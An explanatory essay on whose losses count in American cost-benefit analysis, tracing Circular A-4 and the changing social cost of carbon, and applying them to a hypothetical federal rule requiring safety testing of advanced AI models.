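# Whose losses count: domestic and global standing in cost-benefit analysis of AI catastrophe

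## What is standing, and why does it matter for an AI catastrophe?

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of judging a policy by comparing, in money, what people would gain from it with what they would lose. If the gains are larger, the policy passes. Governments use the method mainly on regulation. Before an American agency adopts a major rule, it prepares a regulatory impact analysis, an official estimate of the rule's costs and benefits.

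The analyst also has to decide who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses count. For most rules hardly anyone argues about this, because the people who pay and the people who benefit live in the same country. But in an AI catastrophe, meaning an event in which advanced AI causes the death of a large part of the population in many countries, most of the dead would be foreigners to whichever government was writing the rule. An analysis that counts only residents would leave them out.

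### How an agency puts a price on risk

The US Environmental Protection Agency's account of cost-benefit analysis in *Mortality Risk Valuation* is a fair guide to American practice. The agency measures a rule's benefit by what people would be willing to pay for the improvement. The cost is the value of the resources used to achieve it, which people usually pay for through higher prices or taxes. When total benefits exceed total costs, those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. They don't have to, so a rule can pass and still leave many people worse off. An executive order requires a formal analysis like this for any rule with an expected economic impact of $100 million or more.

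Cost-benefit analysis informs a decision but often does not settle it. By EPA's count, only one federal environmental statute, the Safe Drinking Water Act, explicitly calls for a formal cost-benefit analysis, and some statutes forbid one. The general requirement comes from presidential orders, which Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) traces back to the Carter and Reagan administrations.

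To weigh the benefits of a life-saving rule against its costs, analysts need a money value for small reductions in the risk of death. The standard measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total people would pay for small risk reductions that together save one life in expectation. In EPA's example, 100,000 people are each willing to pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL is not the price of rescuing a particular person from certain death. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) explains that analysts add up the small risk reductions across everyone a rule affects to get the number of statistical lives saved. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million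 for 2012.

A single input can decide whether a rule is approved. W. Kip Viscusi, the Vanderbilt economist whose estimates brought the value of a statistical life (VSL) into federal practice, gave an example from the early 1980s in an interview with Merrefield, *W. Kip Viscusi on how the US government assigns monetary value*. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration wanted to regulate hazardous chemicals in the workplace. It valued each death at a few hundred thousand dollars and found that the costs exceeded the benefits, so the White House budget office rejected the rule. Viscusi redid the analysis with a VSL of three to four million dollars, which raised the benefits about tenfold, above the costs. By his account, the White House approved the rule the day after his analysis arrived. Standing is also an input, and for a worldwide harm it can change the total by more than a factor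 of ten.

### Whose gains and losses count

The term "standing" comes from the courts, where a person needs it to bring a suit. Whittington and MacRae (1986) brought it into economics in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*. Dobes, in *Defining Regional "Standing" for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, credits them with coining the term and lists many textbooks, from before and after, that barely cover the subject. Whittington and MacRae complained that analysts took too little care over whose benefits they counted. Their hard cases were foreigners, illegal aliens, fetuses and criminals. They did not think every case had an answer, and mainly asked analysts to address the choice openly. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, found that most government agencies still offered only "permissive or vague guidance".

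The easiest dispute over standing to follow is whether to count criminals' gains. The textbook chapter *Standing and Perspective in CBA* gives the example of a thief who would pay something for the chance to steal a car. The economist Gary Becker counted such gains. As Miceli (2021) recounts in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*, Becker's 1968 model of crime took the net harm of an offense to be the victim's loss minus the offender's gain. George Stigler doubted that society places any value on what a murderer gains from a murder. Zerbe (2023), in *The Assignment of Rights under Economic or Legal Uncertainty*, would value stolen goods at zero to the thief, since criminal law already denies him any right to them. David Friedman sided with Becker, arguing that an economist who begins by sorting people into the deserving and the undeserving has assumed the conclusion that the analysis was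 supposed to reach. Analysts can't settle the question from willingness-to-pay figures, but their choice has practical effects, because leaving out the thief's gain makes heavier punishment and more policing look more worthwhile.

The same difficulty arises with foreigners, even though they have done nothing wrong. Suppose a factory in the United States gives off toxic fumes that drift into Canada. Zerbe (1991), in *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, treated standing as a matter of legal rights. On Dobes's account of this position, an American analysis omits the Canadians' losses because they cannot sue for damages in an American court. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, had started instead from the value assumptions behind cost-benefit analysis and, on Dobes's reading, reached an approach that ignores national borders. Whittington and MacRae replied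 that without a boundary somewhere, the list of costs and benefits would never end. Gayer and Viscusi (2016), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits*, conclude from the later literature that the principles of cost-benefit analysis cannot settle who has standing, and that the answer depends on a society's ethical consensus, especially as expressed in its laws.

A domestic-only analysis counts effects only on a country's own citizens and residents, while a global analysis counts effects on people in every country. Foreign losses can still enter a domestic-only analysis indirectly. Americans, for example, may be willing to pay something to protect Canadians from pollution. Gayer and Viscusi rightly distinguish this from giving Canadians standing, because the analyst is counting an American preference about Canadians. The amount this adds depends on how much Americans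 would give, and it could be far less than Canadians would pay to protect themselves.

### Harms that cross borders

The drifting fumes are an externality, which Viscusi and Gayer (2016), in *Resisting Abuses of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, define as a cost or benefit that falls on third parties and is not reflected in the good's price. The price the factory's customers pay covers its steel and labor but not the coughs the fumes give the neighbors.

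A public good is something people enjoy whether or not they paid for it, such as street lighting. A global public good, such as a stable climate, reaches people in every country. A lower chance of AI catastrophe would also be a global public good, because a safeguard that stops a system from killing people in Ohio will usually also stop it from killing people in Kenya.

Gayer and Viscusi explain why governments tend to supply too little of goods that also benefit people outside their borders. A state deciding how much to clean up a river counts only its own residents' gains, even if towns downstream in the next state would benefit from more cleanup. The federal government can correct this with a matching grant, paying enough of the bill that the state finds it worth doing as much as the whole country would want. No other country offers the United States such a grant for cutting carbon dioxide.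 Gayer and Viscusi say that the standard approach would then be to ignore the benefits to citizens of other countries, who bear none of the cost. The environmental economics magazine Resources reports that other scholars start from the same externality and reach the opposite conclusion, that the world cannot achieve the right level of emission cuts unless regulators count the full damage.

Economists price the carbon dioxide externality using the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the harm that emitting one more ton does to one country or to the world. At a hypothetical $50 a ton, a rule that avoids a million tons has climate benefits of $50 million.

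Estimates of the losses from an AI catastrophe depend heavily on whether they include people outside the United States. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 342.6 million people in the United States and 8.2 billion in the world, so Americans are about 4.2% of the total. If a catastrophe killed the same proportion of people everywhere, about 23 of every 24 deaths would happen outside the United States. Yet many of the companies building the most capable AI systems are American, and American agencies are best placed to regulate them.

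A hypothetical rule that lowers everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million would save, in expectation, about 343 American lives and 8,200 lives worldwide. At $10 million a life, the domestic benefit is $3.4 billion. The global benefit is $82 billion if the analyst values foreign lives at the American figure, which is open to dispute. If the rule cost $20 billion, it would fail a domestic-only analysis but pass a global one. If it cost $1 billion, it would pass both, and the choice of standing would not affect the decision.

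### Three separate questions

People who argue about standing often mix up the questions of whose welfare matters morally, whose welfare an agency may lawfully count, and which number serves the country's own interest. Resources, for instance, lists two of the usual arguments for a global social cost of carbon together, that Americans care about people abroad and that ambitious cuts at home would help international negotiations. Finding the first argument unpersuasive is not by itself a reason to doubt the second.

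Whether a death in Lagos is exactly as bad as a death in Chicago is a moral question, and no statute bears on the answer.

Whose losses an agency may lawfully count depends on statutes, executive orders and judges. Gayer and Viscusi read the Clean Air Act as a law about the air and health of the United States. The Obama administration's working group on the social cost of carbon said in 2010 that the relevant statutes were usually ambiguous and allowed either a domestic or a global measure. An official could agree with Gayer and Viscusi about the Act, and conclude that Congress had not asked her to weigh foreign lives, while still thinking that those lives matter just as much as American ones.

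A government that cared only about its own residents might still use a global figure if that led other countries to act. In the case Resources describes, the United States adopts a global social cost of carbon because it believes China will cut emissions as a result. The higher number is meant to protect Americans, and no Chinese citizen has standing in that reasoning. If China would have cut emissions anyway, this particular argument for the higher number fails, whatever one thinks about the ethics.

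### Why carbon is the main precedent

Carbon dioxide is the closest example regulators have of deciding whose losses count when harm crosses borders. A ton emitted anywhere adds to the same atmosphere, so most of the damage from American emissions falls on non-Americans, and, according to Resources, most of the climate damage Americans suffer comes from emissions abroad. National agencies still write the rules. Because they had to put a number on the harm, officials have taken opposite positions over the years on whether to count foreigners' losses, and have explained their reasons in public documents.

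The United States is now dismantling much of the regulation that produced this record. In February 2026 EPA rescinded its 2009 endangerment finding, the legal basis for its greenhouse gas limits on vehicles, and in September it signed a rule repealing key parts of its carbon standards for power plants (Jones 2026, *EPA Emissions Repeal*). *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (McDonald 2026) found that EPA's estimate of more than $1.3 trillion in savings from the vehicle decision leaves out all the benefits of the standards. The record's arguments about standing still apply to AI.

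The numbers from climate policy carry over to AI much less well. Climate damage builds up gradually, and scientists can already observe some of it, so an economist can sensibly ask how much harm one more ton of emissions adds. An AI catastrophe would be a single event that has never happened, with no unit equivalent to the ton. An analyst has to estimate how far a measure would lower the probability of the catastrophe and multiply that by the loss, without past cases to base the probability on.

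An agency could also decline to make the estimate. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain, according to KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). The agency had earlier estimated that cleaning up fine particles saved more than 230,000 lives a year. Richard Revesz, an environmental law scholar at New York University, objected that the costs to industry are still given in dollars, which makes the benefits easier to ignore. The particle estimates are based on decades of health research, and no estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has comparable support. An agency that followed EPA's reasoning would put no dollar value on preventing such a catastrophe, so its choice to count domestic or global losses would have little effect on the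 analysis.

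## What do official manuals say about effects on people abroad?

American agencies follow a common manual, Circular A-4, in deciding whose gains and losses to count when they analyze a rule. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in 2003 and replaced it with a new version in November 2023. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the 2003 version reinstated. The two versions treat effects on people abroad differently, though the difference is smaller than the dispute over them might suggest.

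### The 2003 circular

Under the 2003 version, agencies focus on "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents of the United States" (quoted by George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). They report a rule's possible effects abroad separately. An agency can therefore report that a rule would save foreigners' lives abroad, but it leaves those lives out of the total it compares with the rule's cost.

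*Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* (Graham and Noe 2026) describes the 2003 version of Circular A-4 as giving primary emphasis to benefits to US citizens while allowing agencies to report effects on people elsewhere. From 2001 to 2006, Graham ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews agencies' rules, and Noe was his counselor. On that reading, an agency can leave foreign effects out of its analysis entirely without breaking any rule.

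The word "residents" includes noncitizens who live in the United States, so a Kenyan nurse working in Ohio has standing but her sister in Nairobi does not.

In explaining why it wanted a new text, OMB (2023) said that the old one mixes two criteria, who is affected and where the effect occurs. It contrasts effects on "citizens and residents" with effects "beyond the borders", but some citizens live abroad, and events abroad can hurt Americans at home. OMB also said that agencies had long counted some effects on foreigners and left out others, often without explaining why. In analyses of trade rules, for instance, OMB had for years used a global estimate of regulatory costs, which includes costs to foreigners. And when a rule raises an American firm's costs, part of the loss falls on shareholders who live in other countries.

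The point about shareholders has some relevance to AI rules. An agency would normally count the whole cost that a rule imposes on an AI company. But if foreigners own a quarter of the company and shareholders bear the cost, a quarter of it falls on people without standing. A strict domestic-only analysis leaves out foreigners' lives, so it should leave out their share of the cost too. A $20 billion cost would then become $15 billion. That would still exceed domestic benefits of $3.4 billion, but the reduction could change the result in a closer case.

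### The 2023 revision

OMB published a draft in April 2023, received 4,498 public comments, had nine outside experts review it, and issued the final version on November 9. For most rules it changed little. The main estimate, which OMB calls the primary analysis, could often go on focusing on citizens and residents. The new part was a set of situations in which an agency might put effects on noncitizens living abroad into that main estimate. The draft, as OMB quotes it, gave four:

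- The effects on foreigners are a useful proxy for effects on Americans that are otherwise difficult to estimate.
- They are a useful proxy for national interests, such as security or diplomacy, that the effects on particular Americans do not fully capture.
- The rule deals with an externality, and regulating it on the basis of its global effects supports international cooperation, because other countries may follow suit or keep up what they already do.
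- International or domestic legal obligations require or support a global calculation.

OMB offered these as examples, so an agency could in principle have argued for another. The final version kept the draft's international approach, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023).

Under the first three items, the analysis counts the nurse's sister in Nairobi only because doing so serves Americans, and under the fourth only because of the law. None of these reasons depends on all lives counting equally, so an official who thought foreign lives had no moral weight could have applied the 2023 circular in good conscience.

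An agency that used a global main estimate was generally supposed to add a separate estimate for US citizens and residents. The draft excused an agency from this if it could not separate the American effects practically and with reasonable accuracy, or if showing them separately would probably mislead or confuse readers. Several commenters wanted OMB to delete these exceptions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, said that an agency can always approximate the American part from the country's share of world population or output. Kenneth Gillingham, an economist and one of the peer reviewers, answered that separating out the true domestic value would be extraordinarily difficult, if not impossible, in some contexts. OMB sided with Gillingham and said that such approximations, while feasible, might not be accurate enough.

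Graham and Noe are unpersuaded. The global social cost of carbon is already so uncertain that they find it implausible that agencies could not provide a rough American figure too. They seem to be right, at least about AI. If a catastrophe killed the same proportion of people in every country, an agency with an estimate of worldwide deaths could multiply it by the American share of world population to get exactly the American part of that estimate.

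Commenters also disagreed about whether a global figure should ever be the main one. The carmakers and the Western Energy Alliance wanted agencies to estimate global effects for every rule, but only as a supplement. Viscusi, another of the reviewers, thought global estimates were useful in the situations OMB had listed, but wanted them to be supplementary and optional. *Advice on Guidance*, an article by one of the peer reviewers, concedes that Americans may gain if a global value makes international agreements more likely. But that gain depends on uncertain negotiation and compliance, and the article recommends limiting the primary analysis to effects on US citizens and residents within the country's borders.

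OMB's 2023 circular did not require agencies to count effects on people abroad, even in a separate table. OMB declined to set one rule for all cases because some regulations hardly affect anyone abroad, and estimating their global effects would take more effort than the estimate was worth.

The item on cooperation was easy to abuse, as OMB's critics pointed out. The American Petroleum Institute and its co-signers accepted that an agency might predict a retaliatory tariff, but called most other claims about foreign reciprocity "extremely speculative". A coalition of 29 business organizations warned of free-riding, in which a country benefits from a protection that others provide but contributes less than its share. Arthur Fraas and his co-authors wanted to let agencies credit only binding agreements, not goals or pledges. By contrast, the economist James Stock expected "predictable tit-for-tat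 responses" when a country regulates a global externality at the globally efficient level.

OMB told agencies to ask, for each rule, whether reciprocity, free-riding or neither was likely, without saying who was right in general. It also told them to hold forecasts about foreign governments to the same standard of evidence as forecasts about American states. That standard is reasonable, and it meant that an agency could not include effects on foreigners in its main estimate by citing cooperation without evidence.

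Some commenters doubted that agencies had statutory authority to count effects on foreigners. OMB replied that legal limits on what an agency may consider when it sets a standard might not limit what it may analyze and publish.

### Which version is in force

OMB announced that the 2023 circular superseded and rescinded the 2003 version. The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, but to most final rules only from January 1, 2025, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center notes. On January 31, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14192. Section 6(b) of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directs the head of OMB to revoke the circular of November 9, 2023, with all its appendices, and to reinstate the one of September 17, 2003.

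The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force, but the records don't clearly show that the order to revoke the 2023 version was carried out. As acting head of OIRA, Clark (2025) told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* that they must keep following Circular A-4, but did not say which version. A May 2026 copy of OMB's web list, *Circulars*, still shows the 2023 version, but the list looks out of date. It also gives December 2023 as the date of an appendix on discount rates that OMB has since revised in *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs*, with rates that run through December 2026. Graham and Noe, writing in March 2026, treat the 2023 guidance as rescinded and report that the administration has returned to the 2003 version's discount rates.

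Circular A-4 does not appear to have been revised in 2026. OMB's 2026 notice on discount rates concerns a different manual, Circular A-94, and states that the new rates do not apply to regulatory analysis. Graham and Noe discuss changes to A-4 only as something a future administration might make.

Circular A-94 covers federal spending, while A-4 covers regulation, and OMB rewrote both along similar lines in 2023. When Robinson wrote *Guidance Is Not Enough*, the Trump administration had revoked the new A-4 but not the new A-94. If that is still so, the method of analysis could depend on how the government tries to make AI safer. An agency that requires companies to test their models must use the 2003 A-4, but one that asks for money to test the models itself would use the 2023 A-94.

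Graham and Noe predict that future versions of A-4 will eventually compromise by requiring agencies to report national and global estimates separately for climate rules, so that policymakers can decide how much weight to give each. They add that publishing some global figures may encourage other countries to consider how their own climate rules affect the United States. Their prediction covers only climate, but the same format would suit rules against any worldwide hazard. Agencies required to use it could no longer leave foreign effects out of their analyses, as both existing versions of A-4 allow.

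### A federal rule on testing AI models

Suppose a federal agency proposes requiring companies to test their most capable AI models for dangerous behavior before release. As in the earlier hypothetical, the rule would save about 343 lives in the United States and 8,200 worldwide, at a cost of $20 billion. Almost all of the other 7,860 or so people saved would be foreigners living abroad. The table shows where each group's prevented deaths would go in the agency's analysis.

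| Who would otherwise die | 2003 circular (in force) | 2023 circular (revoked) |
|---|---|---|
| People living in the United States, citizens or not | Main estimate | Main estimate |
| US citizens living abroad | Main estimate, though the wording is unclear | Main estimate |
| Foreigners abroad, if the agency can show a reason such as those OMB listed | Separate table, or nothing | Main estimate, usually with a separate estimate for Americans |
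| Foreigners abroad, if it cannot | Separate table, or nothing | Separate table, or nothing |

Under the 2003 text, the main estimate is $3.4 billion in benefits, at $10 million a life, and $20 billion in costs, so the rule's costs exceed its benefits by $16.6 billion. The agency may report the 7,860 foreign deaths in a separate table, worth about $79 billion if it values them at the same $10 million each, but it cannot add them to the total.

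If a catastrophe abroad cut off trade or left Americans less secure, the agency could count those losses in the main estimate, because they fall on Americans.

Under the 2023 text, the agency would have needed a reason to count the foreign deaths. The argument that they are a proxy for effects on Americans looks weak here, because the agency can calculate American deaths from the same estimate of risk. The argument from national interest is somewhat better, since the United States would certainly be worse off if its allies' populations died. But a proxy should be roughly the size of the thing it stands for, and it is hard to see why America's diplomatic and security interests should be worth $79 billion just because the foreign lives are. The argument from legal obligation would depend on whether the United States had entered into an agreement on AI testing that called for or supported a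 global calculation. The agreement would not necessarily have to be a treaty, because OMB noted that executive agreements can also create such obligations.

The remaining argument, cooperation, is probably the agency's best. Some governments might be more willing to impose a testing requirement on their own companies if American companies already faced one. The agency would need evidence for this, and would have to address the possibility that other countries would benefit from the safer American models and do nothing themselves. If the evidence was good enough, all 8,200 deaths would enter the main estimate. The rule's benefits would then be $82 billion and would exceed its costs by $62 billion. The agency would normally also show the $3.4 billion benefit to Americans alone.

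If the agency showed that other countries would copy the rule, and that this would double the reduction in risk to Americans, the gain to Americans would rise from $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion. The 2003 wording seems to let an agency count the extra $3.4 billion, since it goes to residents, but the rule would still fail. Under the 2023 text, the same evidence could have justified counting every foreign death at full value. That looks like far too much credit for the cooperation if the aim was to serve Americans. It makes more sense as a way of counting foreigners for their own sake, but OMB did not give that reason.

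An analysis under either text might have contained the same two numbers, but which one is the main estimate still matters because agencies have to justify their rules. Clark reminded them that, except where the law forbids it, they may regulate only after a reasoned determination that the benefits justify the costs. Graham and Noe argue that courts increasingly demand the same, and cite the Supreme Court's statement in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. An AI company that sued to stop the testing rule would only have to quote the agency's own main estimate, and the agency would have to argue that it had based its decision on a separate table.

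The order that restored the 2003 circular also restricts new rules based on their costs, regardless of their benefits. For every significant new rule that imposes costs, an agency must take at least ten deregulatory actions and offset the new costs, within the total OMB allows it for the year. The testing rule's full $20 billion counts against the agency whether the rule would save 343 people or 8,200.

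Rules that serve a national security function are exempt. Clark explains that a rule qualifies only if the agency's cost-benefit analysis shows that its primary direct benefit is better national or homeland security. For an ordinary binding regulation, OIRA must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip the usual public notice and comment. An agency that wanted the exemption would therefore have a better chance if it described its tests as protection for the United States, because counting the 7,860 people abroad would not help it qualify.

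## How has the United States switched between a domestic and a global social cost of carbon?

Since 2010, American presidents have reversed one another three times on whose climate losses count. The Obama administration counted losses worldwide, the first Trump administration counted only American losses, and the Biden administration counted worldwide losses again. The second Trump administration prefers an American count in principle, but has told agencies to put almost no dollar value on climate harm.

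Over these years the official price of a ton of carbon dioxide has ranged from $1 to $380. Changes in standing explain only part of that difference, because each administration also changed other parts of the calculation.

### What moves the price

In a 2009 rule on fuel economy, the Department of Transportation put the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide at $2 for the United States and $33 for the world, according to *The social cost of carbon in U.S. regulatory impact analyses* (Johnson and Hope, 2012). Official numbers rarely isolate the effect of standing this well. If a rule avoided ten million tons at a cost of $100 million, it would fail a cost-benefit test using the domestic figure, which gives climate benefits of $20 million, but pass using the global figure, which gives $330 million.

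The discount rate can matter as much as the choice between domestic and global damages. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that much of the harm from a ton emitted today will come decades or centuries from now. Economists discount future losses by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. A loss of $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today at a 2% rate, $5 at 3%, and 12 cents at 7%. A 7% rate therefore gives almost no weight to losses suffered by people living a century from now, whichever country they live in.

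Damage models are computer models that estimate how much a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet and how much that warming costs. Their estimates differ on both the total damage and where it falls.

The table shows the main official values, most of them from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The rows use dollars of different years, and $1.00 in 2007 bought about as much as $1.23 in 2020.

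| Year and source | Whose harm | Discount rate | Value of one ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Department of Transportation | United States | Not stated here | $2 (2007 dollars) |
| 2009, Department of Transportation | World | Not stated here | $33 (2007 dollars) |
| 2010, interagency working group | World | 3% | $21, central estimate (2007 dollars) |
| 2019, EPA power plant rule | United States | 3% | $8 (2016 dollars) |
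| 2019, EPA power plant rule | United States | 7% | $1 (2016 dollars) |
| 2021, interagency working group | World | 2.5% | $89, emitted in 2030 (2020 dollars) |
| 2023, EPA | World | 2.5% | $140, emitted in 2030 (2020 dollars) |
| 2023, EPA | World | 1.5% | $380, emitted in 2030 (2020 dollars) |
| 2025, White House guidance | United States, if anyone | None | No official value |

### The global value of 2010

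The government began putting a dollar value on carbon emissions partly because of a 2008 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court faulted fuel-economy regulators for giving no value to cuts in carbon dioxide emissions. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA started using a social cost of carbon in its analyses after that ruling. In 2009 the Obama administration set up an interagency working group to produce one set of estimates for every agency.

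The group ran three climate-economic models and published its results in 2010. Its central estimate was $21 a ton, and it told agencies to test their conclusions with $5, $35 and $65 as well. All four values were global. The $5, $21 and $35 figures used the same models and differed only in the discount rate, which was 5%, 3% and 2.5% respectively. Lowering the rate from 5% to 2.5% therefore raised the estimate sevenfold without any change in standing. The $65 figure kept the 3% rate but assumed much worse damage than expected.

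The working group thought climate change called for an exception to the usual domestic focus because American emissions do harm in every country and the United States cannot solve the problem by cutting only its own. Legal Planet's *The Social Cost of Carbon* mentions two further reasons: most of the available models were already global, and the United States needs other countries to count American losses in their own policies (the reciprocity argument).

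Some economists thought $21 was far too low even though it counted damage worldwide. Johnson and Hope reran the three models with discount rates they considered better suited to harms that fall on later generations. They got values from 2.6 to more than 12 times the central estimate, or roughly $55 to $250. The working group had given foreigners standing, but it treated a dollar of damage as equally bad wherever it fell. Johnson and Hope objected that losing a dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Equity weighting, which gives extra weight to losses in poor regions, raised the government's figures by similar multiples.

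One of the models, FUND, assumed that extra carbon dioxide would greatly improve crop yields in the early stages of warming. Johnson and Hope point out that a high discount rate can then make the social cost of carbon negative, meaning that emitting another ton counts as a net benefit to the world. This happens because the better harvests come soon and most of the damage comes late.

The main court challenge to the global value failed. In 2014 the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators and counted worldwide climate benefits in their favor. Zero Zone, a refrigerator maker, and an industry association sued, arguing that the department had compared global benefits with costs to the United States alone, under a statute about national energy conservation. In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the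 standards. The judges accepted as reasonable the department's explanation that carbon emitted in the United States affects the climate everywhere, and noted that the challengers had not identified any global costs that the department had left out.

The companies' complaint was fair in principle, since an analysis that counts foreigners' gains should also count their losses. Johnson and Hope had conceded that American rules might raise the price of goods that foreigners buy, but thought any such effect would be orders of magnitude smaller than the cost to the United States. The Seventh Circuit allowed the department to count harm abroad but did not require any agency to do so, and a later administration was free to stop.

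### The domestic values of 2017

In March 2017 President Trump signed Executive Order 13783, which disbanded the working group, withdrew its estimates, and required any new estimates to be consistent with the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which focuses on citizens and residents. EPA then produced interim values using models and assumptions similar to the working group's, but it counted only domestic damage and used the circular's two default discount rates, 3% and 7%. In its 2019 power plant rule, EPA put the domestic damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $8 using the 3% rate and $1 using the 7% rate.

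Because the models hardly changed, we can roughly separate the effects of the other two decisions. The working group's last estimates before the order, restated in 2020 dollars, put the worldwide harm from a ton emitted in 2030 at $62 with a 3% discount rate. EPA's domestic estimate at the same rate was about $8.60 in 2020 dollars. Excluding harm outside the United States thus reduced the estimate to about a seventh of the global figure. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% then reduced the domestic estimate to about an eighth of its value at 3%.

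The higher discount rate did at least as much as the change in standing to lower the social cost of carbon to $1, though people argued about it less. Standing also had a considerably smaller effect here than in the 2009 pair of estimates, where the domestic figure was only a sixteenth of the global one. The damage models disagree about how much of the harm falls on Americans.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the low values played a role in a number of rules that repealed or revised those of earlier administrations. A rule that cuts emissions is hard to defend and easy to repeal when the cuts are valued at $1 a ton.

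Legal Planet argued that courts were unlikely to force EPA to count global harm, but that an agency that ignored it would need a cogent explanation. This is roughly what happened in *California v. Bernhardt* (2020). In 2016 the Interior Department issued a rule to limit the venting, flaring and leaking of natural gas on public and tribal lands, and in 2018 it rescinded most of the rule. Its analysis of the rescission counted only the domestic harm from methane, the main component of natural gas and a strong greenhouse gas. California, New Mexico and several environmental groups sued, and Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal district judge in California, threw out the rescission.

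She accepted that the president could withdraw the working group's documents. But she held that the withdrawal did not change the best available science, and that the department still had to justify replacing the old estimates with a figure that economists had widely criticized. One of her objections would matter even to an official who gave no weight to foreigners, because it concerned harm to Americans. The domestic figure left out citizens living abroad, the foreign property of American companies, and the effects of damage elsewhere on trade and security.

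Three months after *Bernhardt*, a federal judge in Wyoming struck down most of the 2016 rule, finding that the department had used a law about wasted gas to regulate air quality. *Bernhardt* is a district court decision, so it does not bind other judges. It shows that an agency can lose by using a poorly explained domestic figure, but a better explained one might have survived.

### Back to a global value, and up to $190

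On his first day in office, in January 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 13990, which reestablished the working group. A month later, the group reinstated its global estimates, adjusted for inflation, while it worked on new ones. The central value was $51 for a ton emitted in 2020. At a 2.5% discount rate, the value for a ton emitted in 2030 was $89.

The 2021 change mostly reversed the 2017 change. Foreigners regained standing, which multiplied the price by about seven at a given discount rate, and the 7% rate was dropped. The damage estimates were the ones the group had used before 2017, which were higher than its 2010 estimates because it had updated its models. In 2010 the group had valued the same ton, emitted in 2030, at $50, or about $61 in 2020 dollars, so inflation explains only part of the difference between $50 and $89.

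Two groups of Republican-led states sued, one led by Missouri and the other by Louisiana. They argued that the president had no authority to impose estimates of the social cost of carbon on agencies and that the estimates would lead to expensive regulation. In February 2022 a federal judge in Louisiana sided with Louisiana's group and barred agencies from relying on estimates based on global effects. About a month later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order, and the Supreme Court declined to step in.

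The courts rejected both challenges without ruling on whether agencies may count losses abroad. The Eighth Circuit ruled against Missouri's group in October 2022, and the Fifth Circuit dismissed the Louisiana case in April 2023. Both courts held that the states lacked standing to sue because the estimates would not harm the states until an agency used the estimates in a rule, which the states could then challenge. The Supreme Court declined to hear Missouri's appeal later in 2023.

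EPA published new estimates that December, together with its rule on methane from oil and gas drilling. It had rebuilt the calculation along the lines the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended in 2017, using newer research on damages and lower discount rates. The best-known estimate, $190 for a ton emitted in 2020, uses a 2% discount rate.

The 2021 and 2023 values were both global, so the increase to $190 did not come from a change in standing. For a ton emitted in 2030, the value at a 2.5% discount rate rose from $89 to $140, mainly because of the new models. Lowering the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% raised it again, from $140 to $380. EPA also changed how it applied a discount rate when future growth is uncertain, so these figures don't perfectly separate the effects of the models and the rate, but the rate clearly had a large effect. Friedman wrote in the New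 York Times that the Biden administration's figure "was adjusted for inflation and jumped to $190 per ton". The inflation adjustment produced the $51 figure of 2021. Most of the later increase was a real change in the government's estimate of the harm.

Counting foreigners explains only part of the difference between $1 and $190, so people who attribute all of it to standing badly overstate the effect. Standing raises the estimate by a factor of about seven on the 2017 numbers and about sixteen on the 2009 pair. The rest comes from discount rates, differences in model quality, and some inflation.

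### From a domestic value to almost no value

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14154, "Unleashing American Energy". It disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. Any remaining estimate had to follow the 2003 Circular A-4 as far as the law permitted, including on domestic and international effects. The order also required EPA to issue guidance within 60 days and to consider eliminating the social cost of carbon from federal decisions. Eleven days later, Trump ordered the 2003 circular reinstated for regulation in general.

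On May 5, Clark (2025) told agencies in White House memorandum M-25-27, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, to limit their analysis of greenhouse gas emissions to the minimum their governing statutes plainly require. If a statute requires no analysis, the agency should remove emissions as a factor from its own rules and guidance. Clark expected "few to none" occasions for putting a dollar value on emissions.

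The memo also limits agencies to considering domestic effects unless they are obligated to analyze effects abroad. This limit will rarely matter if nobody is calculating a dollar figure. In 2017 the Trump administration had reduced the number of people whose losses counted, and in 2025 it also stopped putting a dollar value on most of the remaining losses.

Clark justified this by citing uncertainty. He listed eight problems, including how much emissions are changing the climate, how fast every country's economy and population will grow, and which discount rate to use. He argued that a dollar figure would therefore mislead the public and cause officials to weigh highly uncertain numbers against more concrete ones. Some of these uncertainties are real, and the official figures have varied enormously, but uncertainty about the size of a harm is usually a reason to report a range, as the 2010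 working group did. Leaving out the number also makes the harm easier to ignore, as Revesz said of EPA's decision on fine particles.

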